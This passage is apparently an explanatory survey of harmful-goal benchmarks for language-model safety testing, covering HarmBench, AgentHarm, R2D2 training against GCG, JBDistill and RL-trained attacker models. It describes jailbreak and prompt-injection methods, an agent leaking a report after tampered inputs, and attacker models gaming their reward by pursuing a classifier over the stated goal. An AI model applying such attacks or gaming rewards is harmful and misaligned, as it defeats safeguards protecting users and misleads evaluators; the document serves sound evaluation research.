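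AgentHarm's tasks contain a harmful request, whereas *X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies harms that nobody asks for. In its introductory example, a user tells an agent to email this week's report to the client contact named in a shared document. Someone has tampered with the information the agent relies on, and an internal report leaves the company. The agent is allowed to make each call, as with the six routine edits that Mao and colleagues describe. *X-AgentRed* requires that every user request in the test can be completed safely, and that the user neither asked for the harm nor authorised it. Refusing would therefore be the wrong response, and a curator would have no harmful request to put on a list.

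Jung and colleagues built a simulated environment with 30 services and 914 tools, and ran 250 scenarios against each of four models from 2026. The share that ended in harm was 7.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, 18.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 19.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.6% for GLM-5.2. These results show that recent models can cause harm while carrying out harmless instructions. The rates come from a single run in simulation and depend on how well the attacker model constructs its scenarios, so they don't estimate how often such accidents happen in ordinary use.

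Nobody could list all these scenarios in advance. With 914 tools, there are about $914^5\approx 6\times10^{14}$ possible sequences of five calls. Most make no sense, but even a tiny fraction would be far too many to write by hand, and each new service adds more.

### Does refusal carry over to unlisted goals?

A defender of short lists could reply that models learn to refuse harmful requests in general, rather than one by one. If safety training does produce this general tendency, a few hundred goals may be enough to measure it, and the gaps in the list matter much less.

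Some research on the inner workings of models supports this view. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), researchers removed weights (the numbers a model learns in training) identified with examples from one category of harm, then tested the model on another category, excluding examples that belonged to both. They concluded that different types of harm share a mechanism. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) reports a similar pattern in training. Qwen and Llama models rewarded for harmful answers in one category became almost as compliant in the others. The main exception was a model trained on privacy violations.

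In both experiments, changing a model's production of one category of harmful text also changed its production of another. Protection may not spread as easily, because a model also has to recognise a request as harmful to refuse it. A model with a single refusal mechanism could still fail to apply it to an unfamiliar kind of harm.

Studies give mixed evidence on whether different kinds of refusal share a mechanism. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found that each had its own direction in the model's internal activations. However, pushing the model along any of these directions had a similar effect, and all of them shared a core of features. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) studied two categories in Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from 2024, and found features whose removal selectively reduced refusal in one or the other.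 If an attack can do the same, it could disable refusal in an unlisted category without changing the results on the listed ones.

Gaps in training data can have this effect without any attack. The safety-trained models in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) did badly on HarmBench's copyright goals. The researchers think this is probably because the training data had too few good examples about copyright, and they left the category out of their test. What the models had learned about refusing other harms evidently did not extend to copyright, though copyright is an unusually hard case because a request for song lyrics looks innocent. The researchers noticed the problem only because HarmBench has a copyright category.

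The most direct evidence comes from testing the same models on listed and unlisted goals. Andriushchenko and colleagues withheld 30% of AgentHarm's tasks from publication and ran seven models on both the public and withheld sets. The harm score in the table is the average score for completing the harmful tasks, with partial credit for unfinished ones. All scores are for plain requests, with no attack.

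| Target model | Harm score, public tasks | Harm score, withheld tasks | Refusals, public tasks | Refusals, withheld tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 45.3% | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 20.7% | 26.1% | 76.1% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 14.4% | 15.8% | 85.2% | 66.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 12.0% | 85.2% | 73.5% |

Harm scores were close on the two sets, which supports using short lists, but the three Claude models in the table refused the withheld tasks noticeably less often than the public ones. Their harm scores stayed low because they also did worse on the withheld tasks they attempted. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not refuse, it scored 91% on the public tasks and 37% on the withheld ones. Some of the difference in refusals may be chance, because the withheld set's 132 tasks are presumably four variants each of only 33 goals.

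The withheld tasks are also the easiest kind of unlisted goal to generalise to, because the same people wrote both sets for the same 11 categories and the same kind of tools. When Andriushchenko and colleagues moved from chat to tools while keeping the subjects similar, GPT-4o's refusal rate fell by 23 percentage points. A modest list can probably represent goals that closely resemble its entries, as long as failures are not too rare. The evidence gives much less reason to trust it for a category with no entries, or for an agent when the entries are chat requests.

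## Why do fixed goals go out of date, and what does it cost to write new ones by hand?

A list of harmful goals that represents a kind of harm well when it first appears may represent it badly two years later. Once the goals are public, developers can train models to refuse them and researchers can tune attacks to them. Companies also revise their policies and release models with new abilities, while the list stays the same. Skilled people can write new goals, but it takes them a lot of time.

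### Training on the list

Published goals make convenient training data. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) describes monitors that learn to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. One of the training sets contains 2,000 harmful requests, and 897 of these come from existing benchmarks: 337 from AIR-Bench, 250 from AdvBench, 135 from HarmBench, 133 from StrongREJECT and 42 from JailbreakBench. The researchers kept near-identical requests together when they separated training data from test data, which protects their own results. But anyone who later ran HarmBench on a monitor trained on this set would partly be testing it on its training data.

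Developers of commercial chat models rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't make this kind of count. Hu and colleagues argue that if a developer trains a model to refuse the listed goals, a higher refusal rate may only mean that the model has memorised them. This is plausible, but they did not measure it.

Guard models, which are classifiers that screen requests before the main model receives them, show the largest measured gap between old and new prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public datasets, including JailbreakBench, and on 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell by only 6.5 percentage points. Young suggests that some guard models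 had trained on the public prompts.

But the two sets also differ in other ways. At least 500 of the public prompts were harmless, while 135 of the 145 new ones were harmful. This can't explain most of Qwen3Guard's drop, because Qwen3Guard must have flagged more than 80% of the harmful public prompts even if it classified every harmless one correctly. The style of the prompts is a bigger problem. Many of the new prompts present a harmful request as academic research or a business task, whereas most of the harmful public prompts are jailbreaks shared online in 2022 and 2023. A guard model could have learned to recognise the older style without seeing those exact prompts, and still miss the newer style.

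A fairer test would use fresh prompts in the same style as the public ones. AgentHarm's withheld tasks come close to this. Three Claude models refused them noticeably less often than the public tasks, but Andriushchenko and colleagues ran these tests for the paper that introduced the benchmark, so the models could not have trained on the published tasks. A gap between public and private goals can therefore appear without contamination.

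Rewording the requests also lowers refusal rates. For the models studied in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour*, the median refusal rate was 94% on the basic set of harmful requests, 65% when the requests were superficially reworded and 5% when they had a persuasive framing. A model that had memorised the wording of a list would show this pattern, but so would one that had never seen the list and judged requests mainly by how alarming they sound.

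Developers can check for contamination in their own data, and some have found very little. *StepGuard* (2026) introduces a guard model that checks an agent's work step by step. The researchers used vectors that represent meaning to find the closest match in their training data for each test example. When they compared only the users' instructions, at least 99.7% of the test examples on every benchmark had a similarity below 0.90 to their closest match. The descriptions of the agents' tools overlapped more, but a version of the model trained on filtered data did not do systematically worse. The check covers only the data the researchers added, and the language model they started from may already have seen some of the benchmarks.

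Stronger evidence of contamination comes from outside safety, in research Young cites on software engineering benchmarks, where contamination inflated scores four- to fivefold. Researchers have documented that goals from HarmBench and similar lists end up in training data, but the size of the effect on scores is still unknown.

### R2D2: training against a fixed pool

Mazeika and colleagues deliberately trained a model against an attack, with a method called R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense). The example is useful here because they describe the training in detail and tested the model against many other attacks.

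HarmBench trained R2D2 against GCG, an attack that appends a string of characters to a request and keeps changing the string until the target model is likely to begin its answer with a phrase the attacker chose. Generating a GCG test case from scratch takes far too long to repeat at every training step, so R2D2's training uses a pool of 180 test cases, each paired with a target phrase, and keeps improving them as the model changes.

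At each training step, the software picks eight test cases at random, and GCG updates each of them five times against the current model. The software then adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\big(1-f_\theta(t\mid x)\big)-\log f_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}}\mid x)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

where $f_\theta(t\mid x)$ is the probability that the model answers test case $x$ with the target phrase $t$. The first term makes the target phrase less likely, and the second makes a fixed refusal more likely. The last term comes from ordinary conversations and keeps the model useful. Every 50 steps, the software resets a fifth of the pool to keep the test cases varied. Over 500 steps, the software draws each test case about 22 times on average.

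Mazeika and colleagues compared R2D2 with Zephyr 7B, which has the same base model but went through a further stage of training. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) per test case for HarmBench's standard and contextual goals.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B, standard | R2D2, standard | Zephyr 7B, contextual | R2D2, contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 90.5% | 0.0% | 90.0% | 21.0% |
| AutoDAN | 97.5% | 10.5% | 96.0% | 43.0% |
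| PAIR | 70.0% | 57.5% | 85.0% | 67.0% |
| TAP | 83.0% | 76.5% | 91.0% | 78.0% |
| Plain request, no attack | 83.0% | 1.0% | 86.0% | 48.0% |

On the standard goals, R2D2 resisted GCG completely, but TAP still succeeded on more than three-quarters of them. PAIR and TAP produce readable prompts, unlike GCG's strings of characters. Training made R2D2 refuse the goals in some wordings but not others. A developer who tested it only with GCG would have thought the problem was almost solved. Mazeika and colleagues suggest training against several different kinds of attack.

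The plain requests are more informative about the goals because they involve no attack. Zephyr complied with similar shares of the standard and contextual goals, but R2D2 complied with 1% of the standard ones and 48% of the contextual ones. So the training transferred well to short, self-contained requests but much less well to requests that refer to a passage of text.

This may have happened because the training goals resembled the standard ones. HarmBench's rules allow training on goals of the same type as the test goals, as long as they differ in meaning. The improvement against GCG holds on the test goals alone, where GCG's ASR was 69.4% for Zephyr and 6.3% for R2D2, so it doesn't look like simple memorisation of the list. But separate test goals can reveal poor transfer to a new type of goal only if they include that type. HarmBench's test set includes contextual goals, which AdvBench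 lacks.

### Tuning attacks until the scores reach the ceiling

Researchers can also fit an attack to a fixed list of goals, even without meaning to. In *Attack Atlas*, Rawat, Schoepf and colleagues (2024) found that most red-teaming work used goals from AdvBench, often as few as 50. With so few goals, a researcher can look at each failure and adjust the attack until it succeeds.

An attack can also overfit to the judge. Mazeika and colleagues point out that PAIR and TAP used the same classifier to guide the search and to score the final result, which rewards prompts that exploit the classifier's mistakes. HarmBench reduces this problem by letting attacks use a second judge during the search, whose mistakes only partly overlap with the main judge's. The main judge shared 26 of the 51 errors that the second judge made on responses labelled by people.

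Attack success rates on HarmBench have risen a great deal, but nobody has established how much of the rise comes from tuning. Hu and colleagues list rates against GPT-4o of 12.5% for GCG, 39% for PAIR, 97.5% for the more recent J2 and 99.5% for their own method, Jailbreak-Zero. Much of the rise is presumably real progress in attacks. But the list is a poor way to compare the best methods when their results are this close to 100%. On a list of 200 goals, the difference between 97.5% and 99.5% is four goals, which could easily be chance.

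A score near the ceiling still means that attackers can get almost any listed response from the target model, but it can't show which attack is better or whether the next one is an improvement.

Plain requests have the opposite problem. GPT-4o refused almost all of the standard goals in Golchin and Wetter's test, so a stricter model would have little room to improve. Gemini 3 Pro and the fast version of Grok 4, both from 2025, had not reached such a high refusal rate. Few, if any, HarmBench scores seem to have been published for models released in 2026, so it is unclear how well the list still separates current models.

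### Changes in policy and ability

A list can also become outdated even if nobody trains or tunes on it. Hu and colleagues object that curators cannot keep lists of examples up to date when policies change frequently. Four companies' policies guided HarmBench, but its list does not gain a new goal when one of those companies adds a rule.

Some goals go out of date because they refer to events that have passed. One of HarmBench's misinformation goals concerns a supposed bias of the US Federal Election Commission towards the Biden administration, which left office in January 2025. A model's response to this goal may still show how it handles political misinformation in general, but the request no longer resembles what someone trying to influence an election would ask for.

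The right goals also depend on where a company uses the model. In an example from Rawat and colleagues, a question about building a bomb is harmful in a general chatbot but may be legitimate in an application for a defence organisation. They also argue that an online shop's chatbot needs tests for toxic language, while a tool that summarises internal documents probably does not. When a company puts an existing model to a new use, some old goals become irrelevant and new ones become necessary.

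As models become more capable, their scores on at least one part of HarmBench can go from low to high even if they are no more willing to comply with harmful requests. A copyright goal counts as achieved only if the model reproduces the protected text, which small models often can't do. Mazeika and colleagues found that plain requests for protected text succeeded on 4% of the copyright goals for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 10% for the 14-billion-parameter model and 26% for the 72-billion-parameter model. They attribute the lower rates to the smaller models being incapable of the task.

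For the other goals, a clear attempt is enough, so better abilities do not directly raise the score. But better abilities can create harms that the list does not include, as tool use did.

There is little direct evidence on how quickly goals go out of date. HarmBench covers 12 of 45 risk categories, but this is weak evidence because HarmBench and the taxonomy both appeared in 2024, so most of the gap probably existed from the start. Measuring the rate would require comparing the same list of goals with successive versions of the policies.

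### Ways to slow the decay

HarmBench splits its goals into development and test sets, which discourages researchers from tuning on the test goals. But all 510 goals are public, so the split only works if researchers choose not to tune on the test set.

A private set, such as AgentHarm's withheld tasks, gives stronger protection because developers cannot train on tasks they have never seen. But other researchers cannot inspect the tasks or repeat the test, so they have to trust the people who hold them. Testing a commercial model also sends the requests to the company that runs it, so the set may not stay private after repeated use.

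Periodic renewal avoids some of these problems. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to rebuild a benchmark with little human effort. The method, JBDistill, takes a set of goals and runs existing attacks, such as TAP, against four small open models to produce a large pool of attack prompts. A selection program then keeps the prompts that worked on the most models, and the researchers use them to test models that played no part in the selection. Every model receives the same prompts, so the results are comparable. When the benchmark goes out of date, its owners can add newer models and attacks and rerun the process.

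Zhang and colleagues tried several rules for selecting prompts. The table compares two of them with HarmBench's plain requests on ten models.

| Measure | HarmBench, plain requests | JBDistill, most successful prompts | JBDistill, best prompts for each goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ASR per test case | 18.4% | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| Goals achieved at least once, average per model | 18.4% | 66.9% | 85.4% |
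| Goals with at least one prompt in the benchmark | 100% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Pairs of models with clearly different scores | 75.6% | 71.1% | 84.4% |

The last row gives the share of the 45 pairs of models whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Choosing the most successful prompts overall gave the highest ASR, but it left 45 of the 200 goals with no prompt and separated fewer pairs of models than the plain requests did. Choosing prompts goal by goal kept all 200 goals and separated the models better. A benchmark builder who wants only a high ASR will therefore tend to drop the goals that are hardest to achieve.

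This experiment used HarmBench's 200 standard goals, and running the process again would produce new wordings of the same 200. New wordings help if models have memorised old attack prompts, but they don't add missing categories of harm or replace outdated goals. Zhang and colleagues note that users can supply their own goals, but someone has to write them.

Renewable benchmarks were still uncommon when *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) appeared. The survey describes systematic dynamic safety benchmarks as a direction for future work.

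### The work behind one goal

Writing the request itself is only part of the job. To add a goal to a list like HarmBench, a curator has to:

1. Read the policy and find something it forbids that the list doesn't already include. For AIR 2024, this meant 24 policies.
2. Write a request specific enough for a judge to decide whether a response fulfils it. A contextual goal also needs a passage of text. Mazeika and colleagues took theirs from public websites and journal articles, and often cut them so that a non-expert could not use them to do harm.
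3. Check that it is not a dual-intent request.
4. Decide what counts as success. HarmBench has a general set of criteria, for example that vague or very short responses do not count.
5. Ask an expert where necessary. In biology or chemistry, a layperson may not know whether a request is dangerous or whether the answer is correct.

Some of this work applies to every goal on the list. Mazeika and colleagues developed their success criteria over several months, starting from those of the 2023 competition, and often revised them when they found a response that the existing wording did not cover. They also selected 600 responses for people to label, to test the judge. But a new kind of goal can require new criteria and a new judge, as HarmBench's copyright goals and AgentHarm's tasks did.

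No published figure seems to exist for the hours or pay that went into a single goal on any of these lists. Human red-teaming in general has the same gap. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six exercises, most of them by companies, and found no standard for what to report. They recommend that organisers disclose the time, computing, money and expert help an exercise used.

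One of the six is a 2022 study by Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, who published 38,961 attacks. People can write attacks in large numbers, but an attack is not a checked goal with a success criterion. Cheaper labour also affects which harms people explore. Participants in that study worked under time limits, and some kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to elicit. According to Feffer and colleagues, subject-matter experts usually have fewer time limits and explore different risks in more detail. Paying a crowd for more attacks may therefore produce more examples of harms that are easy to elicit and none of the difficult ones.

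In the absence of real figures, an invented example gives a sense of scale. Suppose that a team wants 20 goals for each of AIR 2024's 314 categories and that each goal takes 15 minutes:

$$314\times 20\times 15\ \text{minutes}=94{,}200\ \text{minutes}=1{,}570\ \text{hours}$$

At fifteen minutes per goal, writing one edition of 6,280 goals, slightly more than AIR-Bench contains, would take one person 1,570 hours, or most of a working year. Fifteen minutes is probably optimistic, since the HarmBench researcher who checked whether a search engine could meet a goal allowed ten minutes for that step alone. At one hour per goal, the total would be 6,280 hours. If one goal in ten also needed an hour of an expert's time, that would add 628 hours at a much higher rate of pay.

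A large organisation could manage this once. Repeating it every year, or whenever a policy changes, is harder to justify, especially for academic groups. But not every update has to be a full edition. If a company adds a single rule, writing 20 new goals at 15 minutes each would take five hours, plus any expert review.

### The cost of running the attacks

New goals also need new test cases, and some attacks are slow. GCG took about 20 minutes to generate one test case for a model with 7 billion parameters on an A100, a graphics processor made for data centres. For one test case on each of HarmBench's 400 text goals, this comes to

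$$400\times 20\ \text{minutes}\approx 133\ \text{GPU-hours}$$

for a single target model. The whole of R2D2's training took about the same, 16 hours on eight of these processors. Mazeika and colleagues report GCG results for 19 models, some of them much larger than 7 billion parameters. At 133 hours each, this attack alone would have taken more than 2,500 GPU-hours.

Generating one GCG test case for each of the 6,280 goals in the invented example would take about 2,090 GPU-hours per target model. Results from a new edition also can't be compared with older results unless someone reruns the earlier attacks and models on the new goals. The total work therefore depends on both the number of new goals and how many earlier results researchers want to keep comparable.

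Other methods need much less computing. PAIR uses at most 90 queries per goal, and a plain request needs only one. JBDistill runs the compute-heavy attacks once, on its four small models, and then reuses the resulting prompts for every model under test. This saves a lot of computing when there are many target models, but it doesn't adapt the attacks to each one.

Rawat and colleagues also warn that continuous red-teaming can quickly become expensive, because new attacks keep appearing and developers keep changing their models. They think it is impractical to cover every attack and every kind of harm, and advise practitioners to put the likely and the severe ones first. This is sensible advice for a company with a limited budget, but someone has to judge what is likely or severe before the test, and a harm nobody has thought of will not be prioritised.

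### What human authors contribute

Automation could most easily save time at the writing stage, because a language model can quickly produce thousands of candidate requests. But if they are as repetitive as AdvBench's, removing duplicates will take up some of the time saved.

Human curators also have to screen out dual-intent requests, which means estimating who sends each request and why. Mazeika and colleagues give the example of a request about modifying a virus. It sounds dangerous, but many students and researchers have good reasons to make it, and they plausibly far outnumber the people who would misuse the answer. A generator that follows the wording of a policy could easily include this request in a list of harmful goals.

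People who know a particular workplace can also supply goals that a general policy would not suggest. A bank employee knows which documents must stay inside the bank and which approvals colleagues tend to skip, and can write tests based on this knowledge. A generator might produce similar goals if given the same information, but much of it may never have been written down.

People also overlook some harms, as the categories missing from HarmBench show, and several people writing from the same policies will often think of the same things. They are therefore most useful for checking whether a candidate request is really harmful, whether it differs from existing goals, and whether an answer would help an attacker. These checks probably take longer than writing the request, so a generator that needs a person to do all of them would save less time than the number of requests it produces suggests.

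## Can a language model write the goals, and can an attacker then achieve them?

A language model can write candidate goals much faster than a person can, and a second model can learn to attack a target model to achieve them. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) combined the two at OpenAI in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. They produced thousands of goals with little effort and an attacker model that often got past the target's training. In one of their two experiments, however, the attacker mostly made the target misbehave in some way other than the one the goal specified.

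### Two jobs instead of one

Earlier methods traded variety against success. Reinforcement learning produces an attacker model that succeeds often but repeats itself, as Perez and colleagues found. Prompting a model that hasn't been trained to attack gives varied test cases that rarely work. Beutel and colleagues use such a model to supply variety, then use reinforcement learning to make the attacks succeed.

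A generator $G$ first writes the attack goals. At this stage they only have to differ from one another, and it doesn't matter whether they would work as attacks. The attacker model $A$ then turns each goal $g$ into a test case, the target model $M$ responds, and training looks for the attacker model with the highest average reward $R$ over the generator's goals:

$$A^{*}=\arg\max_{A}\;\mathbb{E}_{g\sim G}\Big[R\big(M(A(g)),\,g\big)\Big]$$

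A fixed goal set limits $g$ to the goals on its list. With a language model as the generator, the tester can run it again to get new goals whenever the old ones stop being useful.

### Two sources of goals

The first generator uses few-shot prompting, giving a language model two example goals and asking for 200 more that are all quite different. One example is to make the target model tell the user that they have won a car. Variants of the prompt ask for questions to answer, phrases to repeat, websites to link to or styles to write in. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the goals for the experiment.

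At 200 goals per request, a language model would need about 30 requests to write as many goals as the experiment had examples (5,766). Writing 6,280 goals by hand would take 1,570 hours at 15 minutes each. This comparison overstates the model's advantage, because the 15 minutes include checks that are not part of a request for 200 goals, such as whether a goal is harmful and whether it duplicates another.

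The second generator extracts goals from existing conversations. Beutel and colleagues started with a dataset that Anthropic researchers had built in 2022, in which people tried to get harmful responses out of a chatbot. A language model reads each conversation and writes down what the person was after, which gave 5,000 goals for training and 654 for testing. The goals are varied because many people with different ideas wrote the original conversations, but they cannot include a harm that none of those people tried.

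In the experiments, the goals that GPT-4 Turbo invented were mostly harmless in themselves, such as stating the capital of Australia, and the harmful goals all came from people. OpenAI's announcement of the research, *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), describes GPT-4 Turbo brainstorming kinds of criminal advice, such as how to steal a car, but the experiment on unsafe responses used the converted conversations. The research therefore supports the claim that a language model can write many varied goals, but it doesn't show whether the model would think of a harm that people had missed.

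### A yes/no question for each goal

The generators also write a short success criterion for each of the thousands of new goals. For example, if the goal is to tell the user that they have won a car, the criterion is that the response mentions winning a car. The software turns the criterion into a yes/no question about the response and asks a language model to answer it. The reward is the probability that this model assigns to "yes", so a near miss can receive a slightly higher reward than a complete failure.

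Beutel and colleagues call this a rule-based reward. It removes the need for a single classifier that recognises every kind of failure. Testers can also add a goal that no existing classifier covers, because each goal comes with its own criterion.

HarmBench's success criteria took months to develop, whereas a language model can generate a criterion in seconds and nobody has to read it. The prompt for converting conversations therefore calls for precise criteria, such as that a response explains in detail how to embezzle money, rather than just how to commit a crime. Even so, one example in the prompt is loose. Its goal is to get a particular US senator's home address, but its criterion only requires the response to give an address, so an invented address or somebody else's would pass.

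### The reward as a product

The attacker model can make several attempts at each goal. After each one, the software tells it whether the attempt succeeded and asks for a different one. In the multi-step version of the method, the attacker model trains on sequences of five attempts. The single-step version trains on one attempt at a time. The reward for an attempt has four factors:

| Factor | What raises it | Which attempts it applies to |
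|---|---|---|
| Success | The target model's response meets the criterion | All |
| Closeness to an example | The test case resembles a simple request for the same goal | The first |
| Difference | The test case is unlike the earlier attempts at the same goal | All after the first |
| Length | The test case is short | All |

$$R = R_{\text{success}}\times R_{\text{example}}\times R_{\text{difference}}\times R_{\text{length}}$$

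A factor that doesn't apply to an attempt becomes a constant.

The closeness factor keeps the attacker model from using the same attack for every goal. Each goal comes with an example, a plain request that would rarely work by itself. Because the goals differ, their examples do too, and an attacker model that has to stay close to the examples also has to vary its test cases.

The difference factor compares an attempt with the most similar earlier one. The software represents each test case $p$ as a vector $\phi(p)$ and, for the $T$-th attempt, calculates

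$$R_{\text{difference}} = 1-\max_{t<T}\;\mathrm{sim}\big(\phi_{\text{style}}(p_t),\,\phi_{\text{style}}(p_T)\big),\qquad \phi_{\text{style}}(p)=\phi(p)-\phi(p)P$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity and $P$ is a projection onto the directions that the goals themselves span. Subtracting $\phi(p)P$ removes most of what the test case is about and leaves mainly how it asks. Without this step, two requests with the same structure would look different merely because their topics differ. (The software also rescales the result before using it.) The length factor closes a loophole, since padding a test case with irrelevant text is an easy way to make it different.

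Beutel and colleagues multiply the factors so that the attacker model can't get a high reward while neglecting one of them. Suppose one attempt scores 0.9 for success and 0.1 for difference, and another scores 0.5 for both. If the remaining factors are 1, the products are 0.09 and 0.25, so the balanced attempt gets nearly three times the reward. Averaging the two scores would give both attempts 0.5.

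### Prompt injection

The first experiment tested prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in material a model will read, such as a web page or tool output, to make the model do something its user did not ask for. The target was GPT-4 Turbo. The attacker models were about the size of GPT-3.5 and had no safety training, because a safety-trained model may refuse to write attacks.

Following any instruction from a third party counts as a failure, even if the instruction is harmless, so harmless goals were good enough. No general classifier could judge the result, because an answer that names the capital of Australia is fine if the user asked for it but a sign of injection otherwise. Success was therefore measured only by the goal's own criterion.

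Beutel and colleagues trained the attacker models on 4,664 examples in which the injected text appeared in a web page. They tested them on 1,102 examples with different goals, in which the injected text appeared in the output of a software function. Each attacker model made ten attempts per test goal. The figures below are averages over those attempts and, for the trained models, over three training runs. The diversity scores are based on the similarity between test cases, and a higher score means more variety.

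| Attacker model | Success per test case | Diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot prompting, no training | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Single-step training | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Multi-step training | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Multi-step training, difference in style only | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.62 |

Training raised the success rate at least sixteenfold and reduced overall diversity only slightly. The differences among the three trained versions are less certain, because runs of the same method varied a good deal (by about 0.10 for the single-step version). The test goals were held out from the attacker models' training, but the same generator wrote both the training and test goals, as with the held-out part of AdvBench.

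### Unsafe responses

The second experiment used the goals from the converted conversations to elicit the kind of content that HarmBench tests for. OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier that scores text for several categories of harmful content, could serve as a general judge. The attacker model's success reward was the average of the classifier's score and the score from the goal's own criterion. For the main results, Beutel and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the classifier's highest score was above 0.5.

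They compared their methods with plain reinforcement learning, which rewards only the classifier's score and shortness, and with a curiosity method, which also penalizes attacks that resemble recent ones. The last column of the table shows the results for the same attacks when judged by the specific goal.

| Attacker model | Success, by the general classifier | Diversity | Success, by the specific goal |
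|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot prompting, no training | 0.01 | 0.24 | not reported |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Curiosity method | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Single-step training | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Multi-step training | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Multi-step training, difference in style only | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

The multi-step method does well on the first two measures. Its success rate was ten percentage points lower than that of plain reinforcement learning, but its attacks were far more varied. Plain reinforcement learning found an attack that worked and repeated it almost word for word.

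The multi-step attacker models received 654 different test goals, and 86% or 79% of their test cases drew a flagged response, but only about 3% drew the response that the goal asked for (last column). The other flagged responses were real failures if the classifier was right, and a developer would want to know about them, but they don't count as coverage of the goals on the list.

When the best of the ten attempts at each goal is counted, plain reinforcement learning succeeded on 100% of the goals according to the classifier, but it met none of them according to the goals' own criteria. Anyone who read the 100% per-goal rate as coverage would wrongly conclude that the attacker model had achieved every goal on the list.

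The 3% is a rate per test case, so the multi-step attacker models could have achieved anywhere from about 3% to 30% of the goals at least once. Ten attempts at each of 654 goals make 6,540 test cases, and 3% of these is about 196. These successes would cover 20 goals if they were concentrated on as few as possible, or 196 if each was on a different goal. The attacker models therefore failed every attempt on at least about 70% of the goals that the generator had supplied.

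A long list of generated goals therefore doesn't show that a test has probed many of them. Every attempt at some goals may have failed, while others may never have been seriously attempted, and the overall success rate doesn't distinguish between these cases.

### Why the attacker model left its goals behind

Beutel and colleagues explain that the two success scores together were harder to satisfy, and that the attacker model often ended up pursuing the classifier's score and largely ignoring the criterion. The way they combined the scores probably made this worse. They multiplied the four main factors so that none could be neglected, but the success factor for unsafe responses was itself an average:

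$$R_{\text{success}} = 0.5\times R_{\text{criterion}} + 0.5\times R_{\text{classifier}}$$

An attacker model that always triggers the classifier but never meets the goal earns 0.5 every time. A model that tries for both, and gets either both or neither, earns more only if it succeeds on more than half of its attempts, so it does better to ignore a hard goal. Multiplying the two scores would have left almost no reward for attacks that trigger the classifier but miss the goal, and Beutel and colleagues mention multiplication as an option that would change how the model learns. But untrained attacks succeeded only 1% of the time, so with multiplied scores the attacker model might have earned too little at the start to learn anything.

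This shortcut did not exist for prompt injection, because the criterion was the only source of reward for success. An attacker model that made GPT-4 Turbo do something other than the goal therefore received almost no reward.

The multi-step versions did worse than the single-step one (0.03 against 0.15), which is harder to explain. One likely reason is that the closeness factor applies only to the first attempt. From the second attempt on, only the criterion ties the test case to its goal, but the attacker model had learned to neglect the criterion, and the difference factor rewards it for moving away from earlier attempts. A further experiment fits this explanation: when the researchers removed the closeness factor from the single-step method and kept the criterion, the results resembled those of plain reinforcement learning. The variety on unsafe responses evidently came more from the examples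 than from the per-goal criteria. However, the researchers ran each configuration only once, and their results generally varied between runs.

### Listing the goals and training for new ones

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) object to the practice behind this problem. They argue that most earlier researchers never specify the attacker model's goals and let a content classifier decide what counts. An attacker model trained this way might learn to elicit only profanity, even if the classifier can detect many other kinds of content. They recommend listing the goals explicitly and reporting the success rate for each. The zero for plain reinforcement learning in the OpenAI experiment supports this recommendation, since that method's general success rate was 96%.

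Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA also wanted an attacker model that can pursue goals it never trained on. They took their goals from garak, an open-source vulnerability scanner for language models. The training goals were mostly to elicit text that content classifiers recognise, such as insults, threats, slurs and sexually explicit text. The held-out goals came mainly from computer security and included malware, code that imports software packages that don't exist, and control codes that can interfere with a user's terminal. These held-out goals test transfer harder than new goals from the same generator would.

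Each goal is a broad description. A large open model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, writes specific examples of the goal, ways of disguising the request, and a rubric of five yes/no questions for judging the response. The software combines the examples and disguises into instructions for the attacker model, 36,220 for training and 29,400 for the test on held-out goals. The attacker, a smaller model called Qwen3-8B, then learns by reinforcement learning to write attacks from these instructions. Its reward is 1 for a success, 0 for a failure and −0.2 for output that the software cannot read as an attack.

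| | Training goals | Held-out goals |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | A language model with the generated rubric | garak's own detectors |
| Qwen3-8B without training | 33.9% | 20.9% |
| Best attacker model, by validation score | 85% | 29.4% |
| Best attacker model trained against Qwen3-8B | not reported | 37.8% |

Training clearly transferred to the held-out goals, but it multiplied the success rate there by only 1.4, compared with 2.5 on the training goals. The attacker model trained against Qwen3-8B did better on the held-out goals, with a factor of 1.8, but it was not the one selected by validation score, which used only the training goals. A tester with a new goal would have no held-out results for choosing an attacker model, so 29.4% is the fairer figure.

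The two columns also use different judges, so failure to transfer doesn't fully explain the drop from 85% to 29.4%. Many of garak's detectors match fixed text patterns and can miss successful attacks when the output takes an unexpected form.

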